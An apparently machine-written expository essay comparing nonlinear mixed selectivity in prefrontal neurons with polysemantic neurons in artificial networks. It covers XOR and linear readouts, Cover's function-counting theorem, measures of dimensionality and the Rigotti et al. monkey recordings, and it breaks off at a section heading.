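# Nonlinear mixed selectivity in prefrontal neurons and polysemantic neurons in artificial networks

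## Neurons that respond to more than one thing

A neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity when its firing depends on a combination of circumstances in a way that no sum of their separate effects can reproduce. For instance, a neuron might fire strongly when an animal sees object A while following rule 1, but stay near its resting rate for object A under rule 2 and for object B under either rule. Neuroscientists find such cells in the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that supports planning and flexible behaviour, and in the hippocampus, which supports memory and navigation. Many of them think the mixing is useful. People who study artificial neural networks have found neurons that seem similar, in that each responds to several apparently unrelated things. They call these neurons polysemantic, and for years most researchers in the field have treated them as a nuisance.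 Do the reasons for valuing mixed selectivity in the brain also apply to polysemantic neurons?

Neuroscientists used to think that each neuron responds to one feature of the world, which defines its job, and that a population therefore divides into classes of specialists. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) trace this view in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*. It fit early visual cortex well but other areas poorly. In motor cortex, for example, the activity of cells correlated with the trajectory and speed of a movement and also with muscle force, and the correlations drifted over time. The idea that neurons have mixed selectivity still met strong resistance. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, recall that someone at a major meeting accused one of them of "turning cortex into a bowl of porridge".

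### From firing rates to points in a space

To find out what a neuron responds to, an experimenter has to vary something and record the neuron's activity. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical design. On each trial an animal hears a tone and moves to a port on the left or the right, and the pitch determines which port is correct. The larger reward is given for a correct left choice on some trials and for a correct right choice on others. Pitch and reward context (which side gives the larger reward) are the task variables, the properties that vary from trial to trial. A condition is one combination of their values, such as a high tone when the right port gives the larger reward, so two pitches and two contexts make four conditions.

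The experimenter counts a neuron's spikes (brief electrical pulses) per second and averages the count over many trials of the same condition. Repeating this for N neurons fills a table with one row per neuron and one column per condition. Each column describes the whole population in one condition with N firing rates, which can serve as coordinates. If two neurons fire at 5 and 20 spikes per second, the population is at the point (5, 20) in a plane. A third neuron adds a third dimension. Distances and angles work the same way for a hundred neurons, although nobody can draw that space. In this activity space, each axis is the firing rate of one neuron and each condition is one point. The arrangement of the points is the geometry of the population's activity.

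### Three kinds of selectivity

Take a neuron with firing rate r and two task variables, a and b. For any neuron at all, one can write

r = c + f(a) + g(b) + h(a, b)

The constant c is the neuron's average rate over all conditions. The term f(a) is the amount by which each value of a raises or lowers the rate, averaged over the values of b, and g(b) does the same for b. The interaction term h is whatever remains after f and g have accounted for everything that separate effects can explain. Without that rule, one could shift part of any response into h, and h would have no definite meaning.

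A neuron has pure selectivity if its rate depends on only one variable, so h is zero and so is either f or g. It has linear mixed selectivity if f and g both contribute and h is zero. It has nonlinear mixed selectivity if h is not zero. The term "linear" is slightly misleading, because it means only that the effects add, and f may be a curve of any shape.

Tye and colleagues use a minimal example with a stimulus S and a context C, each either 0 or 1. The table gives the firing rates of three such neurons as a share of each neuron's maximum.

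| Kind of selectivity | Rule | S=0, C=0 | S=1, C=0 | S=0, C=1 | S=1, C=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 1 − S | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear mixed | 1 − (S + C)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Nonlinear mixed | 1 − S × C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the linear mixed neuron, changing the stimulus from 0 to 1 lowers the rate by 0.5 in both contexts. In the nonlinear mixed neuron, the same change does nothing in context 0 but silences the cell in context 1, so the effect of one variable depends on the value of the other. The nonlinear neuron's average rate is 0.75, and each variable shifts it up or down by 0.25, so separate effects alone predict rates of 1.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25 for the four conditions. The actual rates are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The interaction term in the formula is the difference between the actual and predicted rates, which is −0.25, +0.25, +0.25 and −0.25.

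A neuron can even have an interaction term and no main effects. Tye and colleagues describe a mouse that smells banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath and then eats whichever fruit matches. A cell that fires only when the smell and the fruit match responds equally often to each fruit and to each smell. An experimenter who averaged over the smells would conclude that the fruit doesn't affect the cell's response.

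Real firing rates are noisy, so experimenters look for h statistically. They usually start with a linear regression that predicts a neuron's rate from the chosen variables. The neuron counts as pure if only one coefficient differs reliably from zero, and as linear mixed if several do. The experimenters then add products of the variables, such as S × C, to the regression. If the larger model is significantly better at predicting trials that were not used to fit it, the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity.

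All of these labels depend on the experimenter's list of variables. Tye and colleagues point out that a neuron that responds to praise both in an email and in speech can validly be called either mixed for written and spoken praise or pure for praise in general. Kaufman and colleagues make the same point about a neuron that responds to the size and probability of a reward, which looks unmixed when described in terms of the value of an action. Vaccari and colleagues add that a mixed neuron may look pure if the experiment varied too little.

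The geometry of the population avoids this problem because the points stay where they are whatever the experimenter calls the variables. For example, a population might have three neurons, where the first fires at rate C, the second fires at rate S, and the third is one of the neurons in the table. If the third is the pure neuron, the four conditions form a flat rectangle in activity space. If it is the linear mixed neuron, they form a flat four-sided figure with a different tilt. If it is the nonlinear mixed neuron, three of the points lie at height 1 and the fourth at height 0, so no plane passes through all four and they form a tetrahedron.

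### Artificial neurons and features

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A popular choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero. If a neuron receives the inputs S and C, each with weight 1, and subtracts 1 from the total before the ReLU, its output is 1 when S and C are both 1, and 0 in every other condition. This neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity, even though it is about as simple as a neuron can be. So Tye and colleagues call mixing "almost unavoidable" in artificial networks whose input neurons carry different signals, but they find the computational role of the mixed neurons much less obvious.

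Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks produce their outputs, do not usually speak of task variables. Nobody hands them a short list of properties that an experiment varied. They speak instead of features, properties of the input that the network represents. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks and that each corresponds to a direction in activity space, meaning a particular weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. (An article on Transformer Circuits Thread, an online venue for interpretability research, later warned that this way of speaking runs together separate claims, one of them that every feature is one-dimensional.)

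Sometimes the direction lies along the axis of a single neuron. The early image-recognition network InceptionV1 contains neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Olah and colleagues found no sign that anything else commonly makes these neurons fire. A neuron that responds to a single feature is called monosemantic.

Other neurons in the same network are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several apparently unrelated features. The best-known one, unit 55 in layer 4e, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these had something in common by generating images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so the researchers concluded that no subtle shared feature explained the response. However,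 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field had misread its canonical examples.

Language models seem to have such neurons too. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons in a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes polysemanticity as widespread in large language models and as a fundamental obstacle to explaining neurons one at a time.

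The definition includes the word "apparently" because people judge whether two features are unrelated, and their judgement can change. The neuron for written and spoken praise, for example, no longer counts as mixed once somebody thinks of praise in general. Similarly, if cat faces and car fronts turn out to share a property that the network uses, the neuron that responds to both was monosemantic all along.

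### Useful sharing or failed separation

If the features really are unrelated, a neuron might respond to several of them for either of two reasons. Sharing neurons between features may let the network compute or store something that the same number of specialized neurons could not. Alternatively, the network may have failed to separate its features because it had too little capacity or was imperfectly trained. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, has been the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons, and it combines elements of both.

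The choice matters to people who inspect AI systems because most inspection starts by dividing the network into parts. Olah and colleagues wanted to read a network's algorithms from the connections between its neurons. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the one connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, and an inspector cannot consider any of them alone. They hoped to "unfold" such networks into pure features, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons. They described this as essentially the problem that machine-learning researchers call disentangling.

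Much of the field took the first route, training a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to re-express a network's activity as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then study those features instead of the neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list the three observations that motivated this approach: neurons fire on unrelated inputs, representations appear to change from layer to layer, and some computations, such as recalling facts, appear to involve many neurons at once.

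If polysemantic neurons arise because a network failed to separate its features, then breaking them down into pure features is sensible and, done well, loses little. But if sharing neurons between features is part of the computation, a description in terms of pure features may leave that part out, and anyone relying on it to inspect the network could miss how the network reaches its answers. In that case, training networks to avoid shared neurons would also make them somewhat less capable.

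Researchers are debating this issue again. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons of language models are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argue for studying neurons directly. It would help if they are right, because using a network's own neurons requires no second model and no labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than a keyword search and usually worse than a trained classifier. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been trained further.

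### Separate neurons and separate directions

The phrase "failed to separate" can mislead because it has two meanings. In a disentangled representation, each underlying variable has its own direction in activity space, unaffected by the others. A stricter definition requires each variable to have its own neuron. A population can have a separate direction for each variable even if every neuron responds to several variables.

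*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates polysemanticity with two features and two neurons. At first, the first neuron's activity equals the value of feature x and the second's equals the value of feature y, so both neurons are monosemantic. Rotating this arrangement by 45 degrees changes the first neuron's activity to (x − y)/√2 and the second's to (x + y)/√2. Each neuron now responds to both features, and anyone who recorded from them one at a time would call them polysemantic.

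Yet the rotation keeps the directions for x and y at right angles and preserves all distances between points. Adding the two activities and dividing by √2 gives back x exactly, and subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2 gives back y. Firing rates cannot be negative, as (x − y)/√2 sometimes is, but adding a constant to both neurons' activities fixes this and only shifts every point equally. Shi and colleagues conclude that polysemantic responses depend on the coordinate system, whereas the angles between feature directions do not.

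Counting polysemantic neurons cannot establish that a network has failed to disentangle its features. That requires knowing the features' directions and whether they overlap. The neuron axes still matter because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations just before the ReLU changes what the next layer receives. They also matter for interpreting the network, since examining one neuron is much easier than searching for an unknown combination of thousands.

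A rotation produces only linear mixing. Each rotated neuron is a weighted sum of the original ones, so if the effects of two variables add in every original neuron, they also add in every rotated neuron, and the interaction term h stays at zero. A rotation therefore cannot turn the flat rectangle of the pure population into the tetrahedron that appears when one neuron mixes nonlinearly.

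## How nonlinear mixing widens what a linear readout can do

A population of neurons can carry information in a form that the next cell cannot use. In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) give the example of the retina, which has all the information an animal needs to recognise what it sees, but extracting it takes a circuit as elaborate as the visual system. They therefore judge a population by what a linear readout can get from it. A linear readout multiplies each neuron's firing rate by a weight, adds up the results and responds if the total exceeds a threshold. A single unit of an artificial network can do this, so the standard is modest. Pure neurons and linear mixed neurons limit such a readout in the same way, and nonlinear mixed neurons remove that limit.

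### Two variables and the two missing functions

*Limber Neurons for a Nimble Mind* (Miller and Fusi, 2013) discusses a task in which a monkey sees two pictures in sequence and reports whether they belong together. In the simplest version, picture A goes with picture A′ and picture B goes with B′. Let a be 1 if the first picture is A and 0 if it is B, and let b be 1 if the second picture is A′ and 0 if it is B′. Suppose one pure neuron fires at rate a and another at rate b. The four possible pairs of pictures are then the corners of a square in activity space: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

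A yes/no function assigns one of two responses to each of the four conditions, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 such functions. A linear readout of the two pure neurons can produce 14 of them. Two of these give the same answer for every condition, four follow one variable or its opposite, and eight single out one condition from the other three. The two it cannot produce are exclusive-or (XOR), which is "yes" when exactly one of a and b is 1, and its negation, which is "yes" when a and b are equal. The monkey's task requires these two functions, because XOR detects a mismatched pair and its negation detects a matched one.

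A linear readout of these two neurons cannot compute XOR. Let u and v be the neurons' weights and t the readout's threshold. The readout must respond to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so u and v must each be greater than t. It must not respond to (0, 0), where the weighted sum is zero, so t cannot be negative. But then u + v is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the readout also responds to (1, 1), where it should not. The same argument with the inequalities reversed rules out the negation of XOR.

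Now add a third neuron that fires only when a and b are both 1, so that its rate is the product ab. XOR becomes a weighted sum:

XOR = a + b − 2ab

A readout with weights 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5 responds to the two mismatched pairs and to nothing else. The other functions are available too. If f₀₀, f₁₀, f₀₁ and f₁₁ are the answers wanted in the four conditions, with a first and b second, then

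f = f₀₀ + (f₁₀ − f₀₀)a + (f₀₁ − f₀₀)b + (f₁₁ − f₁₀ − f₀₁ + f₀₀)ab

reproduces all four, whatever they are. The four conditions now form a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate any corners of a tetrahedron from the rest.

A linear mixed neuron would not have helped. Suppose the third neuron fires at rate pa + qb + c, and the readout gives it weight w. The readout could get the same result without that neuron by adding wp to its weight on a, adding wq to its weight on b and lowering its threshold by wc. The same holds for a thousand such neurons. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) shows more generally that when all the points lie in one subspace, the number of groupings a linear readout can separate does not depend on the dimension of the surrounding space.

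In contrast, any nonlinear mixed neuron could in principle have replaced ab. With two binary variables, the interaction term h must average zero over each variable, so its values in the four conditions are d, −d, −d and d for some number d. This is the XOR pattern, rescaled and shifted. A readout can use the pure neurons to cancel the separate effects and keep the interaction. If d is small, however, the readout needs a large weight, which also magnifies the neuron's noise, so a neuron that is only slightly nonlinear helps little in practice.

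### From two variables to many

With K binary variables there are 2^K conditions. In a population of pure or linear mixed neurons, changing one variable moves the activity in the same direction and by the same distance, whatever the values of the others. K directions are therefore enough to reach every condition, and the activity patterns for all conditions span at most K dimensions around their mean. A population with every possible interaction has an additional direction for each combination of two or more variables. With three variables a, b and c, the interactions ab, ac, bc and abc raise the total from three dimensions to seven. For K variables the total is 2^K − 1, the most that 2^K points can span.

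The table compares the two kinds of population. Its last column comes from *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, an entry in an encyclopedia of integer sequences.

| Binary variables | Conditions | Dimensions, additive | Dimensions, all interactions | Yes/no functions | Readable from the additive population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 256 | 104 |
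| 4 | 16 | 4 | 15 | 65,536 | 1,882 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 31 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 |

With two variables, the additive population supports all but an eighth of the functions, missing only XOR and its complement. With five variables, it supports only about one function in 45,000. The population with all interactions supports every function in the table.

Variables with more than two values widen the gap between the dimension counts. Fusi and colleagues consider two variables with k values each. Pure neurons can supply at most k − 1 dimensions for each variable, so ten values per variable give 18 dimensions, compared with a possible 99. (They report both figures as one higher, because they count the offset of the points from the origin as a dimension. Numbers in this literature often differ by one for that reason.)

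The number of functions a linear readout can compute rises steeply with dimension because each new dimension adds a weight to adjust. A readout in D dimensions has D weights and a threshold, and these D + 1 numbers can be set to give any yes-or-no answers for D + 1 points, provided that the points span all D dimensions. There are 2^(D+1) possible sets of answers, so each new dimension doubles the number of functions the readout is guaranteed to be able to compute.

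Cover (1964) showed in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* that a linear readout can split p points in D dimensions in 2 × [C(p − 1, 0) + C(p − 1, 1) + … + C(p − 1, D)] ways, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. This assumes the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to D dimensions). For four points, the formula gives 14 ways in a plane and 16 in three dimensions. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, explains the count by adding points one at a time. Each existing split becomes two if the boundary can pass through the new point while still splitting the old points the same way, and otherwise remains one. With more dimensions, the boundary can move more freely, so more splits double.

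For 16 conditions in general position, the formula gives 32 functions in one dimension, 242 in two, 3,882 in four and 32,768 in seven, exactly half of the total. (Four additive binary variables yield only 1,882 because their conditions are the corners of a hypercube, many of which share a plane.) The fraction is always half when there are twice as many points as adjustable numbers, and Cover took this as the natural capacity of a linear readout. The transition around this capacity gets sharper as both quantities grow. According to *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026), in the limit a linear readout can produce almost any randomly chosen function when there are fewer than twice as many points as adjustable numbers. A large population therefore needs only slightly more than half the maximum dimensionality to support most of the possible functions.

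### Why the neurons have to differ

Nonlinear neurons must also differ from one another to produce all these dimensions. If a hundred neurons all fire at rate ab, together they supply only one dimension, though averaging over them reduces the noise. With three binary variables, a population needs at least four nonlinear neurons with different interaction patterns to fill the four dimensions that pure neurons leave empty. Fusi and colleagues therefore name diversity as the second ingredient of high dimensionality.

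The neurons can still be easy to describe. Suppose four cells each fire in just one condition, at rates ab, a(1 − b), (1 − a)b and (1 − a)(1 − b). The readout can compute any yes-or-no function by giving a weight of 1 to the cells for the "yes" conditions and 0 to the others. The four points again form a tetrahedron, so these cells reach the maximum dimensionality. Each cell has nonlinear mixed selectivity, yet somebody who thinks of "A followed by A′" as one thing would say the first cell responds to only one thing. High dimensionality requires neurons that respond to conjunctions, but whether any one neuron should respond to several unrelated conjunctions is a separate question.

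Nonlinear mixed selectivity can help a linear readout when there are fewer neurons than conditions. Suppose there are 16 conditions and only eight neurons. If each neuron fires in one condition, the whole population is silent in the other eight, and no readout can tell those eight apart. The readout can then sort the conditions into two classes in 2⁹ = 512 ways. Eight neurons with broad and varied responses can place the 16 conditions in general position in eight dimensions, which by Cover's formula allows 45,638 ways. This calculation ignores noise, which makes crowded points harder to separate. Shi and colleagues also point out that the number of ways to classify a fixed set of conditions is different from the number of features one can recover from a fixed number of neurons.

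A population cannot have more dimensions than neurons. Twenty binary variables make 1,048,576 conditions, so mixing all of the variables in every way would take about that many neurons. Tye and colleagues argue that real tasks seldom require this. If ten of the variables matter in one task and the other ten in a second task, the brain can mix each set separately with 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048 neurons, as long as something selects the set each task needs.

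### Measures that share the name dimensionality

Neuroscientists have reported both low-dimensional and high-dimensional brain activity, sometimes in the same region. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, argues that these findings probably don't conflict, because the studies measured different things and called them all dimensionality. The theory above is about one of these things, the number of functions a linear readout can produce, which other measures may not capture.

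Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, use the term shattering dimensionality for the number of two-way groupings of the conditions that a linear readout can separate. In practice, they train a readout on every balanced grouping, which puts half of the conditions on each side, and average its accuracy across groupings. The measure is therefore often a percentage, despite its name. Four conditions have three balanced groupings, which correspond to a, b and XOR. Eight conditions have 35, as *The shape of our thoughts* notes. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, used a similar measure on recordings from monkeys.

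Testing the readout on new trials is essential. Noise pushes the measured points off their plane, so a readout can seem to have learned XOR from a population that has no interactions. The noise differs from trial to trial, so this success does not carry over to new trials.

Embedding dimensionality is the number of axes needed to hold the points. It equals the rank of the table of firing rates after subtracting each neuron's mean. Noise in real data raises the rank to its maximum, so researchers commonly use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the points vary most. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, describe the common practice of counting the components needed to account for a set share of the variance, often 80%. A related measure, the participation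 ratio, avoids a cut-off. It is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances of the components.

Intrinsic dimensionality is the number of continuous variables needed to specify where the activity is. Jazayeri and Ostojic give the example of cells in the mouse thalamus that track the direction of the head. Their activity forms a ring, and a single angle specifies the position on it, so the intrinsic dimensionality is one. But the ring is bent and twisted, so it takes up many more dimensions of activity space. Perich describes a similar case in the rat entorhinal cortex, where the activity of more than a hundred neurons traced a two-dimensional surface, shaped like the skin of a doughnut, inside a space of about six dimensions.

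The next table gives the measures for two noiseless populations of three neurons each. Both contain the pure neurons a and b. The third neuron is linear mixed in one population and nonlinear mixed in the other.

| Measure | a, b and (a + b)/2 | a, b and ab |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 3 | 3 |
| Embedding dimensionality, by rank | 2 | 3 |
| Components needed for 80% of the variance | 2 | 2 |
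| Participation ratio | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Intrinsic dimensionality, if a and b varied continuously | 2 | 2 |
| Balanced groupings that a linear readout can separate | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The 80% rule cannot distinguish the two populations. In the second, the third component accounts for only 6% of the variance, so the rule discards it, even though the readout needs it to compute XOR. PCA can also mislead when noise is large. Fusi and colleagues describe three conditions with strong noise in a direction irrelevant to distinguishing them. A cut-off based on the largest noise component would discard dimensions that a readout can still use.

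*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) shows that the usual estimate of the participation ratio is too low when there are few neurons or stimuli. If the true value is large and all neurons and stimuli contribute about equally, the reciprocal of the estimate is roughly 1/(true value) + 1/(number of stimuli) + 1/(number of neurons). With 100 neurons and 100 stimuli, a true value of 50 would give an estimate of about 25. Two laboratories could therefore report different values for the same brain area because one recorded more neurons.

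The neuron ab adds no information to what a and b already carry, so the intrinsic dimensionality is the same in both columns. Nonlinear mixing changes the format of the information, and how much that helps depends on the readout.

### What if the readout is nonlinear?

The 14-out-of-16 limit applies only to linear readouts. A small network with one layer of neurons between input and output can compute XOR from pure neurons, and a single brain cell may be able to as well. Gidon (2020) recorded from the dendrites of human cortical cells, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. Far from the cell body, a steady current often set off repeated electrical pulses that began in the dendrite. Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons* (2020) reported the study's further conclusion that individual compartments of a dendrite can compute XOR, which theorists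 had thought impossible for a single neuron. If the neurons that receive a population's output can do this, perhaps the population can stay pure. Jazayeri and Ostojic also warn against assuming that the brain uses a linear decoder just because an experimenter's linear decoder works, particularly in the higher areas that attract most of the interest in mixed selectivity.

I think this objection succeeds against the strongest version of the theory, which holds that the brain needs mixed neurons to solve problems like XOR. It is less effective against the idea that something has to mix the variables. A network that computes XOR from pure inputs uses intermediate units that respond to conjunctions, and a dendritic compartment that responds to either of two inputs but not to both is itself mixing them nonlinearly. Cover showed more generally that a readout with a curved boundary, such as a sphere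 or another quadratic surface, is equivalent to a linear readout that also receives the squares and products of its inputs. The question is then whether the mixing happens once, in a population that many cells read, or separately inside each readout cell.

Mixing the inputs once has an advantage when many cells read the same population. A hundred readers that each need some function of a and b can all use one set of mixed neurons, whereas with a pure population each reader would have to compute the conjunctions itself. Nonlinear readers can produce more functions than linear ones, but they need more weights to do so, and all of those weights have to be set correctly. Kowalczyk (1993), in *Counting Function Theorem for Multi-Layer Networks*, found that networks with an intermediate layer of threshold units have a maximum capacity of two patterns per weight, the same as a single linear unit.

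*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes also represent information more reliably and efficiently, whatever the task and whether or not the decoder is linear. If so, mixing should appear even where a linear readout could support the animal's behaviour without it. But evidence for this separate benefit would not show that the brain mixes variables to make them linearly readable.

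### New tasks with new weights

Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, define a population's flexibility as its capacity to let a linear readout produce many different functions. For example, a readout of neurons a, b and ab detects mismatched pairs with weights 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5. If the animal must then learn to respond only to A followed by A′, the weights change to 0, 0 and 1. The three neurons fire as before, so any other cell that receives input from them is unaffected. Two separate readouts can also perform both tasks at once.

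Nonlinear mixing makes learning much easier. The brain can train a single readout with a simple rule that adjusts each weight after an error. Cover notes that the standard procedure of this kind finds a correct set of weights in a finite number of steps whenever one exists. With a and b alone, no set of weights solves the matching task, so learning would have to create a new response somewhere upstream. Working out which neuron should change, and how, requires more sophisticated learning rules. Miller and Fusi add that the simple rules also converge faster when the population is high-dimensional.

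Fusi and colleagues also argue for nonlinear mixing on the grounds of flexibility. Training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled neurons in the prefrontal cortex. If each neuron could serve only one task, the monkey would run out of neurons after two or three tasks. This is a good argument against single-task neurons but a weaker one for nonlinear mixing, because other kinds of neurons could also serve several tasks. A pure neuron that signals which picture came first could serve every task that involves the picture, and a linear mixed neuron could serve several tasks too.

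This flexibility has limits. The readout still has to learn the right answer for the conditions it will encounter, and high dimensionality can make it harder to generalise from some conditions to others. Fusi and colleagues consider a population that encodes only one variable to be best for a task that depends only on that variable. Dimensionality can also change with learning, and *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes such a change as monkeys learned a task built around XOR.

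How much mixing a network needs therefore depends on whether its future tasks are known. Tye and colleagues point out that a network trained on one problem needs to represent only the few conjunctions that the problem requires. Backpropagation, the standard training method for artificial networks, sends each neuron a detailed error signal that can shape these conjunctions individually. The case for mixing variables in as many ways as possible is strongest for a population of neurons that lacks such signals or has to switch between many tasks.

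## The prefrontal recordings and their later tests

Nonlinear mixing helps a linear readout only if neurons mix variables strongly enough and in different enough ways. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Rigotti and colleagues, who analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. They concluded that the population's activity had as many dimensions as the task allowed. Later experiments used other tasks and methods, and several found much less nonlinear mixing, or found it only for some variables.

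### A memory task with 24 conditions

The monkeys saw two objects, one after the other, and had to remember the objects and their order. The first was one of four objects, and the second was one of the remaining three. After a delay, the monkeys took one of two tests. In the recognition task, they saw another sequence and released a bar if it matched the first. In the recall task, they saw three objects at once and had to look at the two from the sequence in the correct order. The test stayed the same for blocks of 100 to 150 trials. The three task variables are therefore task type, first object and second object, which give 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 conditions.

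Rigotti and colleagues analysed 237 neurons from area 46, on the side of the prefrontal cortex. One fired when object C came first, and fired more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded mainly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in the recall task and only after object C. No sum of separate effects could reproduce the second neuron's responses.

### Decoding a variable that no neuron signals on average

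Experimenters usually decide whether a neuron carries a variable by comparing its average firing rates. For task type, they would compare its average over the 12 recall conditions with its average over the 12 recognition conditions. To find out what this procedure misses, Rigotti and colleagues added noise to each neuron's activity so that the two averages became equal but the differences between individual conditions remained. They then trained a decoder to identify the task type from the activity of the whole population.

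The decoder performed at chance early in the trial. Its accuracy rose as the monkey saw the first object and then the second, and moved towards the accuracy for the unaltered data, which had peaked close to 100%. Decoding the identity of each object gave similar results when the researchers removed every neuron's average selectivity for that object. Accuracy also rose with the number of neurons.

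A decoder can recover a variable that no neuron signals on average. For example, suppose the monkey has seen only the first object, so there are four recall conditions and four recognition conditions. Some weighted sum of the neurons could equal 1, 1, 1 and −3 in the recall conditions and 0 in all the recognition conditions. Both averages are zero, yet a threshold of 0.5 classifies seven of the eight conditions correctly. No threshold could classify all eight correctly unless the averages differed. With 12 conditions per task, the best possible score for a noiseless linear readout rises to 23 out of 24. Before the first object appears, each task has only one condition, so equal averages mean equal rates and the decoder can only guess. This fits the rise in accuracy over the trial.

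If task type affected the neurons only through its average, removing that average would leave the weighted sum the same in both tasks, and the decoder couldn't tell them apart. Rigotti and colleagues therefore established that interactions between task type and other variables carried information about task type, although a decoder's success doesn't show that any cell in the brain uses that information.

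### Counting the groupings

The researchers estimated dimensionality from the number of ways a linear classifier could sort the conditions into two groups. For 24 conditions, there are 2²⁴ such groupings, or about 16.8 million. Using trials held out from training, they estimated how many of these the classifier could implement, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimensionality. If the classifier can implement all of them, the result is exactly 24. Below that maximum, the logarithm only approximates the dimensionality. As in the counts of Fusi and colleagues, one of the dimensions is the offset from the origin.

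An additive population can reach at most 8 of the 24 dimensions, however many neurons it contains. Without interactions, each variable adds at most one dimension fewer than it has values, so task type adds one and each of the two objects adds three. With one more for the offset, the total is 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8. The other 16 dimensions can come only from interactions.

The dimensionality of the recorded responses reached the maximum. In the delay after the first object, when there were eight conditions, the estimated dimensionality rose to 8 as the researchers added neurons. In the delay after the second object, it rose to 24. The researchers also simulated a population of neurons with pure selectivity and as much noise as the real ones, and its dimensionality stayed below 8. On this measure, 8 dimensions correspond to 256 groupings and 24 dimensions to 16.8 million.

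A population in which each neuron fires in just one condition would also reach a dimensionality of 24. Rigotti and colleagues ruled this out because the neurons typically responded to a substantial share of the conditions, and the most selective ones contributed little to the total. They also argued that their result counts against the idea that all the important mixing happens inside the dendrites of single cells, because the firing rates could then have stayed low-dimensional.

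The figure of 24 is an indirect estimate, because the researchers combined 237 neurons from different sessions and treated them as if they had been recorded at the same time. This discards any noise that neurons share on a given trial. Averaging over more cells removes independent noise but may not remove shared noise, so a combined population can appear easier to decode than one recorded together. Rigotti and colleagues reported that losing the shared noise did not seem to affect decoding accuracy much.

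The estimate also reached its maximum only after the researchers added artificial neurons to the population. They made these by relabelling the objects, so that a recorded neuron's responses to A, B, C and D became a new neuron's responses to B, D, A and C. Relabelling an additive neuron produces another additive neuron, so the method cannot create interactions on its own, and the researchers checked that it did not add artificial dimensions. But the method assumes that if one neuron responds in a special way to object C, the brain has other neurons that respond in the same way to A, B and D. The 24 dimensions are therefore an estimate for a larger population of the kinds of neuron they recorded.

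### Dimensionality on error trials

If the monkeys needed the extra dimensions, the dimensionality should be lower when they made mistakes. Rigotti and colleagues tested this in the recall task, because the monkeys made too few errors in the recognition task. The analysis used 121 neurons that had almost as many error trials as correct trials. With the task type fixed, there were 12 conditions. The dimensionality, measured by counting groupings, was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials.

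The monkeys had apparently not forgotten what they saw, because decoders trained on correct trials identified both objects just as accurately on error trials. The researchers then split each neuron's response into its additive part and its interactions. The gap between correct and error trials remained when they subtracted the additive part, but became negligible when they subtracted the interactions. Differences in the number of trials, average firing rate, variability or overall level of activity did not explain the gap.

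The weakening of the interactions on error trials is the study's strongest evidence that nonlinear mixing matters for behaviour, but it is a correlation. Rigotti and colleagues suggested that once the interactions had weakened, the cells receiving the population's output could not produce the right response. Alternatively, a lapse of attention might have both disturbed the neurons and independently caused the mistake. This second possibility is hard to dismiss because Rigotti and colleagues also argued that strongly nonlinear neurons are more sensitive than pure ones to influences outside the experimenter's control. If so, the interactions would weaken on many error trials even if the monkey made no use of them. To settle the matter, somebody would have to weaken the interactions while leaving the separate responses intact, and see whether mistakes followed.

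### Before and after training

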